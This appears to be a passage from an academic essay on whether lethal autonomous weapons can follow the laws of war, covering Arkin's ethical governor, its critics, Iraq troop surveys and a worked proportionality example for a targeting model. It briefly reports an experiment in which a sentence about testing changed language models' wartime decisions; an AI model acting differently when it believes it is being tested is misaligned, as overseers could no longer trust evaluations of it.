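In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman, who teaches at West Point, raises a more practical problem with learning. He distinguishes following a rule from merely complying with it. A man who types with his shoes on complies with an imaginary rule that typists must wear shoes, but he isn't following it, because it has no influence on what he does. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) that has learned from examples of lawful attacks might comply with the law in the same way. It would learn only something close to the rule that intentionally attacking civilians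 is always illegal. Since nobody can fully see how such a machine reaches its answers, nobody can be sure when it would depart from that rule.

Chupilkin's experiment gives some reason to share this worry, because one sentence about testing changed which factor most influenced many models' decisions about war. Schieman also argued that learned systems perform poorly in situations unlike those in their training data. These systems have become much more general since he wrote, but an enemy will look for the situations where they still fail.

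Arkin's governor stores its prohibitions explicitly, and they allow no exceptions unless people write them in. This doesn't solve Schieman's problem, because the robot's perception software determines whom a prohibition on attacking civilians covers. The governor will never allow an attack on anyone labelled "civilian", but if engineers train the software on examples, whether a particular farmer gets that label depends on a learned approximation.

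### Applying, weighing and setting aside

Arkin could accept the whole argument from codifiability without giving up his project, because he designed the governor only to keep a robot within constraints that people have given it. Like a rifle's safety catch, it isn't meant to exercise moral judgment. The objection therefore has to show that the governor needs judgment even for this limited job. People who say that rules require judgment may mean that judgment is needed to apply them, to weigh them against each other, or to decide when to set them aside, and these claims affect the governor differently.

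Every governor has to apply rules, even one that only blocks shots. But this requires accurate recognition, and whether a machine is capable of that depends on what it has to recognize. A hospital on a map is easy to recognize, while recognizing that a driver is taking a direct part in hostilities may be close to impossible.

Weighing, mainly to judge proportionality, matters only if the governor is allowed to permit some civilian harm. Arkin's prototype is allowed to permit some, and people do the weighing in advance when they fill in its table of limits.

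The need to set rules aside is the most serious of the three for Arkin's design, though it would hardly matter for some other designs. If a governor on a drone flown by a pilot over video link permits a plainly wrong attack, the pilot can decline to fire, so a gap in the prohibitions does limited damage. Arkin's robot cannot decline an attack that its rules require, so a missing prohibition could lead directly to a death unless an operator steps in.

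Schieman describes such a gap in the protection of medical vehicles. The Geneva Conventions protect those that display a red cross or red crescent, but rules of engagement during counterinsurgencies have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that appeared to be giving life-saving care. This was legally defensible and had a military reason, since fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. But the emblem exists so that the wounded can get help. A soldier who sees a man bleeding on the back seat can consider that purpose and hold fire, while a governor whose constraint mentions only marked vehicles would allow the attack.

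A rule can also wrongly forbid a strike, as when a ban on strikes near a clinic protects a mortar crew that is shelling refugees. An operator could then override the governor with a second person's authorization, but only if someone is watching and the radio link works.

### Matthias's case against the governor

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who had worked for more than a decade as a software developer, directed his 2011 critique at Arkin's design. He objects to the name "ethical governor". A steam governor corrects an engine towards a known value, and Matthias argues that the name suggests a similar feedback loop, in which the machine measures how far an action departs from a "reference ethical action" and corrects it. But ethics supplies no such reference, and someone who could already state the right action for every situation would not need a governor to find it.

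This objection works better against the governor metaphor than against the main algorithm. The governor passes or fails each attack without measuring how far it is from the ideal one. Arkin's ethical adaptor, however, is a feedback loop, and Matthias has a point there because its reference value is only the robot's own forecast of the damage.

Matthias also argues that the design overlooks the central role of conscience and dissent in morality. In a 2012 interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he pointed out that some Germans under the Nazis saved lives by refusing orders, and that some soldiers refused to shoot at their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. He thinks both episodes would have been far worse if the regimes had owned robots that obeyed unconditionally.

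Arkin's robot would refuse some orders, because the governor's purpose is to block forbidden attacks. It might well stop a single angry officer from bombing a village. But the army itself enters the constraints behind these refusals, and two authorized people can change even the part of the database that holds the laws of war. A government that wanted to fire on a crowd could rewrite the constraints first. With human soldiers, it would have to persuade or frighten many people, and some might still refuse. This gives citizens a reason to want people in an army even if robots make fewer mistakes in ordinary combat.

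Matthias also complains that Arkin confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. Rules of engagement partly reflect strategy and diplomacy, and morality may forbid something that both the law and the rules of engagement allow. Calling a robot "ethical" because it satisfies constraints drawn from law and military orders assumes that those constraints are good.

In the interview, Matthias discusses rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict that are quoted in Arkin's book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes enemy aircraft flying within enemy territory legitimate targets. Matthias says that the second rule, read literally, covers every aircraft there under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority, including the airliners that the first rule protects. He concludes that the rules contradict each other and are unsuitable as binding instructions.

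The governor deals with such conflicts by blocking an attack if any prohibition applies, even when an obligation requires the attack. If the software classifies an airliner as a civilian object, the governor will block an attack on it. But Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives, and a programmer might treat the rule about aircraft as part of the list of military objectives. Every aircraft in enemy airspace would then count as a military objective, including airliners, so the prohibition would never protect them.

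A pilot would be unlikely to make this mistake, because she knows the rules are not meant to make her shoot down holidaymakers. Matthias therefore goes too far when he says that such rules are unfit to bind anyone. Soldiers manage to work with them because they read "enemy aircraft" in light of the rules' purpose. For a governor to get the same result, someone has to notice the two possible readings and choose between them before the drone takes off.

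Matthias also expanded on the conflict of interest he sees in Arkin's design, telling Reisener and Lehr that a closed circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement outside democratic control. Morality is supposed to be impartial, but an impartial rule will sometimes favour the enemy, and a military will not want to build such a rule into its own weapons. The code is also secret, so outsiders can't check whether the machine follows even the rules its makers claim to have given it. He thinks independent third parties would have to design the moral software, and the public would have to be able to read it.

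Independent design seems the more practical of these two demands. If an army published its exact constraints, the enemy would learn where to put its tanks so that the robots would not fire on them. A government could instead let cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command read the code, though this would not satisfy Matthias's wish for public control. He concedes that someone might be able to build a machine that behaved better in war than a human being if all the necessary conditions were met, but he thinks they are not met in the real world. His case is therefore narrower than that of Purves and his colleagues. It is also in some ways harder to answer, because better technology would not remove an army's interest in permissive rules.

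### Does the law require a person to decide?

Some critics argue that the law itself requires human judgment, so a machine would break it even if its targets were always lawful. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009 with Sharkey and two others, bases his argument on the courts, where judges, juries and witnesses work out whether an abstract rule fits a particular case. Asaro thinks the right to due process is essentially a right to question the rule, and whether it fits one's own case, before people who can understand the answer. Replacing these people with a program would therefore take away the right, even if the program made fewer mistakes.

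Asaro extends the point to war. He reads the laws of war as giving soldiers a duty to consider the human lives an attack may take, not just to complete a calculation. Putting a person in front of a screen does not satisfy this duty if he has no time to think or too little information to disagree. If software ever becomes better than soldiers at recognizing civilians, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers and leave the decision to them.

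This argument is weakest where it moves from the courtroom to the battlefield. A defendant can answer the charge against him, but a soldier asleep in a trench gets no hearing before an air strike, whether a pilot or a program selected him, so the machine doesn't deprive him of one. Asaro can still say that somebody ought to think about the soldier's life before ending it. Many people would agree, but this is a moral claim about killing, and it would stand even if lawyers wrote perfect rules.

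In *Double Elevation* (2020), the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos makes a related argument about what the law should be. He thinks much of his profession has helped to mechanize war by treating law as in principle reducible to an algorithm. Most research on new weapons examines whether they are compatible with given legal rules. Kalpouzos wants lawyers to defend a law of war that depends on judgment in concrete situations and leaves room for emotion and imagination. This is a proposal for how people should understand the law, and someone who prefers predictable laws could reject it.

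In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), Duncan MacIntosh comes close to the opposite view, arguing that law already resembles an automaton. Legislators make the rules, judges may only interpret them, and the police may not rewrite a law they dislike. Officials who decide on refugees by scoring a checklist are, he says, "very slow cogs" in a machine that policymakers designed. In his view, a robot would have to do only one of these limited jobs, without favouritism or fatigue. People would write its program at leisure, with colleagues and interest groups checking it for bias, whereas a soldier has to decide under fire.

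MacIntosh admits that having machines apply the law fits the "rote" conception of law, in which officials apply clear rules literally, better than the "deliberation" conception. On the deliberation conception, law is a continuing argument about ambiguous rules, and each decision needs a judgment that may not follow from any algorithm. He thinks machines could do well enough even then, because the law often leaves several acceptable answers. One example is a computer that sets prison sentences according to how much remorse the offender feels, on a scale from one to ten. The program is crude, but MacIntosh suspects that people might be comfortable living under it.

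In this example, however, a human interviewer rates the remorse and types in the number. Most of the judgment lies in this rating, because the interviewer has to distinguish a sorry burglar from one who cries easily. This fits MacIntosh's view that recognizing things in the world is the hardest part to automate, and that it would be easier to build a robot general than a robot soldier.

He also imagines a computer that picks one of the parties' interpretations of the law at random and then searches past cases for an argument to support it. If it can't find one, it tries another interpretation. Readers who didn't know the choice was random might find its verdicts respectable, but they might change their minds if they found out, especially if they had lost their case. Even when two answers are both defensible, people usually want a judge to have a reason for choosing one and to decide similar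 cases the same way. An army would presumably want similar consistency from its weapons.

MacIntosh, who defends autonomous weapons, concedes that knowing what law is "means in part knowing that sometimes you should break it", and he doubts that another law always exists to authorize the breach. A robot that obeyed the law blindly would therefore not fully understand it, which is very close to McDowell's point.

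### When the judgment has to happen

The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti think that the law obliges armies to exercise discretion during warfare, and that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot do so. In their view, people have already decided, before the fighting, whatever the machine seems to deliberate about.

Many legal systems similarly require public officials to consider exceptions to their policies. A housing officer whose policy is to reject late applications, for example, must consider making an exception for a woman who applied late because she was in a coma. On this view, a commander who sends out a drone for six hours has adopted a policy about everyone it will encounter, but nobody is there to consider an exception when it encounters someone the commander did not foresee.

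In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, accepts that people settle the weapon's behaviour in advance, and even quotes Lieblich and Benvenisti in support. But he draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people have set and decide nothing themselves, so whenever such a weapon kills, a human being has decided to kill.

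Heller adds that armed forces have long attacked without knowing exactly whom or what they would hit. The Mark 46 torpedo, which entered service in the 1960s, searches for any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it in response to a sonar contact. Soldiers also fire at areas where they think enemies are hiding, without seeing any particular person. Heller argues that a legal or ethical requirement to make a fresh decision about each target would rule out these familiar methods too.

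The torpedo is a good counterexample to the view that every target needs its own decision, but it is less helpful for a drone over a road. A torpedo searches a patch of sea for a short time, and any submarine there is unlikely to be carrying civilians. The commander's judgment at launch will probably still be right when the torpedo hits. A drone that searches for hours among farms and villages is more likely to meet something that would have changed the commander's mind. The law could therefore accept decisions made in advance, as long as the circumstances are unlikely to change before the weapon strikes. Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection would then apply with much more force to long searches in crowded places than to a short search of an empty sea.

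Heller also thinks critics exaggerate how much understanding the laws of war require. An attacker may usually target an enemy in uniform without knowing his intentions, so recognizing the uniform is enough. This is true of many cases in wars between states, but it doesn't cover uniformed soldiers who are trying to surrender or civilians who take up arms without a uniform.

Heller's broadest reply is that critics compare machines with an ideal person, who sees accurately, reasons well under pressure and controls their anger. Real soldiers are often frightened, tired or biased, and in a firefight they have little time to consider the value of anyone's life. A duty to exercise discretion protects civilians only if soldiers use that discretion well. But this reply does not show that rules can work without judgment. If soldiers judge badly under fire, that is a reason to have people make more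 of the decisions calmly beforehand, which is what Arkin proposed.

### How far the argument goes

Purves and his colleagues make a much stronger case against the governor that Arkin built than against machines in general. People wrote the governor's constraints by hand. McDowell expected rules of this sort to go wrong, and the robot cannot notice when they do. But the argument does not show that no machine could ever exercise moral judgment, because a machine may learn what nobody can write down.

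Replacing the written constraints with a learned model would help with some unforeseen cases, but the model would still get its standard of right and wrong from people. MacIntosh suggests exposing a robot to our moral reflexes and letting it copy them. The robot would need people with good reflexes to copy, and someone would have to check its copied reflexes when a new kind of case comes up.

A machine that could recognize bad rules would also create a new danger. Few armies would want a weapon that could decide on its own that the ban on bombing hospitals did not apply in a particular case. Engineers could reduce this danger by letting the machine refuse attacks that the rules permit, such as one on a car with a bleeding man in the back, but never carry out attacks that they forbid. People could still die if it mistakenly spared a target who went on to kill. The drone would also still be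 unable to attack the mortar crew beside the clinic, so the refugees would need a person who was watching and had the authority to lift the ban.

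## Is it enough to break the law less often than soldiers do?

Soldiers also mistake farmers for fighters, disagree about how many civilian deaths are excessive, and follow rules when they shouldn't. Arkin's main reply to his critics is that a robot therefore doesn't have to be perfect. He argues that if it broke the laws of war less often than the soldiers it replaced, it would save civilian lives, even if it had no moral judgment.

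### Arkin's standard

Arkin requires the robot to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and to do so "without mission performance erosion", meaning that it still does its military job. He needs the second requirement because a robot that never fired would meet the first but be useless to an army.

He thinks robots could ultimately reach this standard, especially under "bounded morality", by which he means narrow situations with highly specific conditions. Engineers would then not have to reproduce all of a person's moral faculties. For example, a drone that hunts tanks in an empty desert has to recognize tanks and detect when a crew surrenders, but it doesn't have to decide whether to let a frightened family through a checkpoint. This makes the problem much smaller, but only while the situation stays within those bounds. If refugees start crossing the desert, someone has to notice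 that the drone is in a situation its designers didn't prepare it for.

Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers mainly because they would have better sensors and no fear, anger or need to protect themselves. He also lists reasons soldiers keep committing war crimes. Some are states of mind, such as a desire for revenge after heavy losses, contempt for the enemy, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill. A robot would have none of these. But the list also includes unclear orders, pressure to produce a high body count, and the lack of a clearly defined enemy. These causes come from outside the soldier, and they could affect a robot through its settings. A headquarters that wanted more kills could lower the level of certainty required to fire, and every robot would start firing on weaker evidence at once.

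Arkin called his group's work "baby-steps" and expected success "not soon and not easily", even in the wars between states that he had in mind. He supported a UN investigator's call in 2013 for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. But he thought it premature to ban such weapons outright before researchers knew whether the weapons would protect civilians better. If they would, armies might even have a moral duty to use them, much as Human Rights Watch had argued for precision-guided bombs in cities.

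Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, take the argument further and conclude that only ethical autonomous weapons should fight, and that people should leave the battlefield. They set aside whether anyone can build such weapons, and they call a weapon ethical if it follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Their conclusion therefore applies only to a machine that already obeys the law reliably, and nobody has yet shown that such a machine exists.

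### What soldiers said in Iraq

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a survey of American troops in Iraq, which appeared as the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It was the fourth in a series on the troops' mental health and the first to ask about ethics. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, a team of three Army experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006, and also held group discussions. The advocacy organization Human Rights First listed how many of them agreed with statements about noncombatants and torture:

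| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save the life of a soldier or Marine | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
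| I would report a fellow soldier or Marine for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

Only about a quarter said they would risk their own safety for a noncombatant. This supports Arkin's point that robots could take risks that many soldiers will not.

About 10 percent of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant stealing from them, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them (Wood 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels, which also fits Arkin's argument.

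Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report that 37 percent of the soldiers had insulted or cursed at noncombatants, 13 percent had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6 percent had hit or kicked someone unnecessarily. Eleven percent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6 percent said that members ignored them.

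The published figures are not fully consistent. The 13 percent for property damage alone is higher than the 10 percent for all mistreatment. Warner and colleagues also found that 44 percent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Human Rights First gives 55 percent. The analysts may have handled missing answers differently. Either way, a large share of the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for doing so.

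Self-reports are a weak measure of how often soldiers break the law. Some people will hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey. The questions were also about damage and violence "when it was not necessary", and the soldiers themselves decided what had been necessary. A soldier who smashed up a room because he wrongly believed there were weapons in it could honestly deny causing unnecessary damage. The answers therefore mostly cover acts that soldiers regarded as wrong, and leave out many honest mistakes.

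The sample was not typical either. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the figures probably overstate misconduct in the force as a whole. Some of the figures also measure attitudes, and a soldier who approves of torture in a questionnaire may never torture anyone. Wood reports that Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, said troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, but this is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated someone.

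The biggest gap for Arkin's purposes is that the published questions about soldiers' own conduct cover nothing more serious than hitting and kicking. They give no rate of unlawful killings, which a governor is meant to prevent. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that supports Arkin's standard, calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted "staggering". The survey did find a serious problem with discipline, but an armed drone overhead would not stop a soldier from kicking someone during a house search, except perhaps by recording it.

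Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. In late 2007 and early 2008, an American division in Iraq gave its troops a session of 60 to 90 minutes on battlefield ethics, in which their own leaders discussed clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent. The share who reported hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The share who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant rose from 42 to 64 percent.

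The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers whose leaders had just lectured them on ethics may have become less willing to admit misconduct. Timing may also have contributed to the drop in reported misconduct. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), the next survey in the series, found that reports of unethical behaviour rose during most of a deployment but declined after about the ninth month, and the soldiers answered the second questionnaire after that point. Still, if a cheap training session can reduce misconduct even by a third, an army should compare its robots with soldiers who have had the training.

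### Broken rules and mistaken judgments

Soldiers sometimes break a rule they know, as when a man shoots a prisoner to avenge a friend. A governor suits this problem well because it would apply the same prohibition however many of the unit's members had died, provided that the robot recognized that the person was a prisoner.

A governor could also enforce simple rules about places. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* uses the example of the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A drone of the kind Arkin describes would not have fired on the hospital by itself if someone had entered the building's coordinates as a protected place. Keeping a list of protected places accurate takes work, but armies know how to organize it.

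Other violations happen because someone misjudges a situation. Marine Corps University's *Discussion Material for Small Unit Leaders* (2008), a collection of training cases, includes an example from Iraq. A bomb hits the last vehicle of a Marine convoy, killing one Marine and critically injuring two. The survivors come under sporadic and ineffective fire, which they think is coming from a house about 100 metres away. An angry officer tells the squad leader to "clear out those shooters". The Marines storm the house with grenades and rifles. Afterwards they find a woman and two small children dead beside a bed, and no weapons or spent cartridges.

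According to the university's model answers, the attack was unjustified. The Marines had not located the source of the fire, and they ignored the real possibility that civilians were in the house. But the university sees no evidence that they wilfully disregarded the family's safety. It blames the unclear order and the anger and frustration that followed the bomb.

If the officer had sent an armed robot instead, the robot would not have been angry. It would have held its fire if its certainty about the house was below the threshold, as Arkin hopes. But Arkin's governor also uses reports from the military's network, and a report from the angry officer that the house was an enemy position might have raised that certainty above the threshold. If the sensors had not detected the family behind the bed, the software might also have estimated that the attack would harm no civilians. The Marines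 made much the same mistake, because they did not know whether anyone else was in the house and attacked as if nobody was.

Whether a governor blocks or copies a human error depends on where the error occurs. The robot would not shoot too soon out of anger, as a soldier might, but it could still act on a careless report from an angry officer.

Uncertainty about what to do seems common among soldiers. Before their training, 30 percent of the soldiers in Warner and colleagues' study said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, compared with 11 percent afterwards. In the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), officials told Congress that fighting among civilians blurs the distinction between combatants and noncombatants, and that no training can model every scenario. Engineers who train a robot's software have the same two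 problems.

### What a fair comparison would measure

To find out whether robots break the law less often than soldiers, testers would have to count wrongful attacks by both on the same kinds of mission. If an army sends its robots into the desert and its soldiers into towns, the robots may have the better record even if they are worse at recognizing civilians. The testers would also have to count the lawful attacks that each group should have made but did not, because a robot could otherwise do well by rarely firing.

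The result would depend on which soldiers the testers chose. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* requires only that a weapon perform better than the average soldier. But an army that can build an autonomous drone can usually also build one that a pilot steers remotely. Much of the advantage that Arkin expects comes from taking the soldier out of danger and giving the machine good sensors. A piloted drone also keeps the pilot safe and can carry the same sensors, and a governor could block her forbidden shots. An autonomous drone would still be free of the pilot's anger and her tendency to see what she expects, and it would work without a radio link. Arkin points out that abuses have also happened with drones under direct human control, so pilots are not a perfect standard, but they are the people a robot would replace wherever the link works.

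Wrongful attacks may be so rare that it is hard to tell whether robots commit fewer of them than soldiers do. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack a civilian in one engagement out of 1,000. A robot with the same error rate would have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 engagements without a mistake, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence that a robot was better than soldiers. The chance falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 engagements, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the test missions resemble the real ones, but even 3,000 correct attacks on tanks in open country would be poor evidence of how the robot would perform in its first attack beside a school.

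A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths either. Umbrello and colleagues acknowledge that states could be more willing to use autonomous weapons because they are cheap and expendable. If a robot made half as many mistakes per attack but its army attacked three times as often, the number of wrongful attacks would rise by half.

No army or research group appears to have published a comparison of this kind by December 2026. Li and colleagues tested language models on written scenarios but did not give the same scenarios to soldiers. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes that states demonstrate their weapons in realistic tests and certify that they comply with the law, which states could do without revealing the software. Armies could put soldiers through the same tests, but the soldiers would probably do better than in battle because nobody would be trying to kill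 them. Arkin's claim that robots can outperform soldiers is still a forecast, and the survey supports only the part about human failings.

### Killing for the right reasons

Some objections would remain even if robots passed such a test. Purves and his colleagues, who also argued that moral judgment cannot be codified, hold that people who kill in war must do so for the right reasons. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the deaths he causes. Some sociopaths get into every army, but most people would be uneasy about a government that recruited them on purpose. Purves and his colleagues think a policy of using autonomous weapons is wrong in a similar way.

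They call this a strong reason against such weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept that a landmine able to distinguish soldiers from civilians would be morally better in one respect than a mine that kills whoever steps on it, even though the improved mine would select its victims without acting for any right reason.

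The comparison with the sociopath is persuasive partly because a man who cares about nobody may stop obeying the rules when no one is watching. If he would always obey them, and would kill fewer civilians than his comrades, the only remaining objection is to his motives. People whose village was about to become a battlefield would probably still prefer him to his comrades. Nobody, moreover, blames a missile for lacking the feelings that a sociopath, as a person, ought to have.

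Young (2022) replies in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that Purves and his colleagues compare the machine with an ideal soldier. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will act out of hatred or a desire for revenge. Young thinks it is morally better to use a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons. He thinks concern about reasons favours only ideal soldiers, and even then the lives that autonomous weapons might save could outweigh that concern.

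Young is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers, but his preference for the machine needs a further assumption. Suppose 95 out of 100 soldiers fire for the right reasons and five fire out of hatred, and that they hit the same targets as the machines would. If only reasons matter and their values can be added up, the machines are the better choice only if one hateful killing is more than 19 times as bad as one properly motivated killing is good. That isn't obviously true. If the five hateful soldiers also kill people they should have spared, the case for the machines becomes much stronger, but it then depends on the extra deaths.

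Bad motives can also shape an attack before the machine is launched. A commander who hates the people of a town could set a high limit on civilian deaths there, and the drones would apply it without hatred. Young considers whether a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commander's reasons, and concludes that this would not be a good reason to prefer soldiers. He may be right, since hateful commanders can also give orders to troops. Still, an army cannot get rid of bad motives just by replacing the people who fire.

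### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They still object to these weapons, because the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires it, and a person can always decide not to fire. They fear that autonomous weapons would instead attack every lawful target with as much force as the law allows.

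One of their examples comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

Other writers use such stories to argue that war needs compassion. Critics answer that soldiers feel rage as well as pity, so removing emotion might prevent more deaths than it caused. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this reply by defending choice itself. They think human dignity depends partly on the belief that people's fates are not fixed in advance. While a human controls the weapon, both the attacker and the target can still hope for a different outcome, even if it comes from a whim.

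This objection fits Arkin's robot unusually well, because the robot cannot decline an attack that its rules require. It could not spare Orwell's soldier unless somebody had written a rule that covered him. But the robot need not attack every lawful target. A commander could order it to attack only artillery, for example. The army would still lose the chance that someone spares a particular gunner for a reason nobody had foreseen.

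How much this matters depends partly on how often soldiers show such restraint. Orwell's story is one of several that the philosopher Michael Walzer collected about soldiers who held their fire, and we can't tell from a few memorable cases how many others fired. The same freedom that lets soldiers spare a lawful target also lets them kill a prisoner.

It is also unclear whether the argument from choice can succeed without compassion. A drone could be programmed to spare one lawful target in twenty at random. Nobody's fate would be fixed in advance, and every target could hope to be spared, but few people would think this replaced what Orwell did. Shany and Shereshevsky could correctly answer that a random number is not a choice. But then an open outcome is not enough, and it seems to matter that a person saw the man and had a reason to let him live. That brings back the argument from compassion,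 along with the reply about rage.

The objection may also be too broad, because it could apply to artillery. A gunner several miles away is unlikely to notice a detail such as an enemy's trousers. The authors want a person to be able to intervene in the targeting decision, and the gunner can refuse to fire. But he may know only the target's coordinates, and the authors acknowledge that the moral difference is harder to identify when a soldier relies on coordinates from a distant headquarters.

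Shany and Shereshevsky concede that autonomous weapons could be justified if they dramatically reduced harm and suffering, though they want the threshold to be high. They also accept that their argument would weaken if machines could imitate human restraint, but they see few signs that states plan to build such machines. Engineers could add a rule against shooting half-dressed soldiers, but they would have to anticipate each such case, and Orwell presumably did not know that he would spare a half-dressed soldier until he saw one.

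The authors see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and AI that helps a person choose targets. Their objection therefore applies much less to a governor that only checks a pilot's shots, because the pilot could still choose not to shoot the man with the trousers.

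## Have later designs removed the need for judgment?

In Arkin's prototype, people wrote every constraint by hand and filled in the table that limits civilian harm. Later designs give some of this work to software that makes predictions, learns from examples or reads rules in plain English. Some of these designs correct faults in the governor, but people still have to decide what counts as a good result. They may now do so less visibly, for example when they label training data.

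### A design based on the targeting cycle

The most detailed successor is *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), which describes software that could apply every legal test a commander must apply before an attack. The system is a plan, not a working weapon.

The plan follows the targeting cycle, the routine that NATO forces use to prepare attacks. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, divides the cycle into six steps. A commander studies the goals set by higher command, looks for targets that would serve them, compares the available weapons, and assigns a weapon to a target. Troops then carry out the attack, and the commander assesses the result. Officers check that a target is lawful when they choose it, weigh civilian harm when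 they compare weapons, and repeat both checks until they fire.

The software has thirteen modules. Six of them prepare the facts. They list the possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery, and discard any aimed at people or things that the law protects. They then predict what each remaining attack would do and score the results for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians. The other seven modules apply the tests and rank whatever passes:

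- If two targets offer a similar advantage, the software must choose the one that endangers civilians less. This is Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I.
- The expected civilian harm must not be excessive.
- The attack must have the best available ratio of advantage to harm.
- It must achieve at least the minimum that the commander has asked for.
- It must not use a weapon that a treaty forbids.

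If several attacks pass, the software ranks the one with the greatest military advantage first. It compares every option before choosing, whereas Arkin's routine stops at the first acceptable weapon. In Arkin's convoy mission, it would have evaluated the small missile as well as the bomb that endangered the taxi.

Zurek and colleagues want explicit rules for the legal tests and would allow machine learning in the modules that prepare the facts. An investigator could then see which test an attack had passed and by how much, but might be unable to find out why the software had valued the target so highly.

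Kwik and colleagues write the proportionality test as

IH / MA ≤ p,

where IH is the incidental harm to civilians, MA is the military advantage, and p is the most harm allowed per unit of advantage. This p is the coefficient that Statman and colleagues had hoped to get from their experts, who could not agree on it. The framework has a place for the number but does not supply it.

The 2023 paper gives a different version of the test, which seems to contain a mistake. This version replaces harm with a score for civilian welfare, which falls as harm rises, and permits an attack if the military advantage is no greater than p times that score. For a given amount of harm, a greater military advantage would then make an attack harder to justify, which is the reverse of the law. The example below uses the earlier version, which is correct.

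The system gets its inputs from several places:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The possible attacks, and whether each target is lawful | Software, which Zurek and colleagues assume will work |
| The probability of each result | Prediction software |
| How much a result helps the mission or harms civilians | A formula, or a model trained on results that people have scored |
| How probable a result must be before it counts | A threshold, t, with no value given |
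| How much harm is excessive | The coefficient p, with no value given |
| The least advantage worth an attack | The commander's goals |
| Forbidden weapons | A list drawn from treaties |

### One truck and three possible attacks

Suppose a drone finds an enemy command truck parked beside a farmhouse where a family of four lives. The software scores the truck's destruction at 60 points of military advantage. The commander wants at least 40 points from any attack, and someone has set p at 0.02, or one expected death for every 50 points. The drone has three options, with invented figures:

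| Attack | Chance of destroying the truck | Expected advantage | Risk to civilians | Expected deaths | Deaths per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb now | 90% | 54 | 50% chance of killing the family | 2 | 0.037 |
| Missile now | 70% | 42 | 10% chance of killing the family | 0.4 | 0.0095 |
| Missile later, on the open road | 40%, since the truck may get away | 24 | 10% chance of killing one passer-by | 0.1 | 0.0042 |

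The bomb fails the proportionality test, and both missile attacks pass it. Waiting has the best ratio, so it is the only option to pass the minimisation test. But waiting is expected to bring only 24 points, less than the commander's 40. No option passes every test, so the drone holds its fire.

This is probably not what Zurek and colleagues intended. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and Kwik and colleagues say that a commander may reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. The software should therefore discard options that fall short of the goal before it looks for the best ratio. The choice would then be between the bomb and the missile, and the drone would fire the missile immediately.

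With this correction, the outcome depends heavily on numbers that people supply. If the commander had asked for only 20 points, the drone would have waited for the open road, and the family would have been safe. If the people who scored the training examples had led the software to value the truck at 50 points instead of 60, using the missile would have gained only 35 points, and the drone would not have attacked at all.

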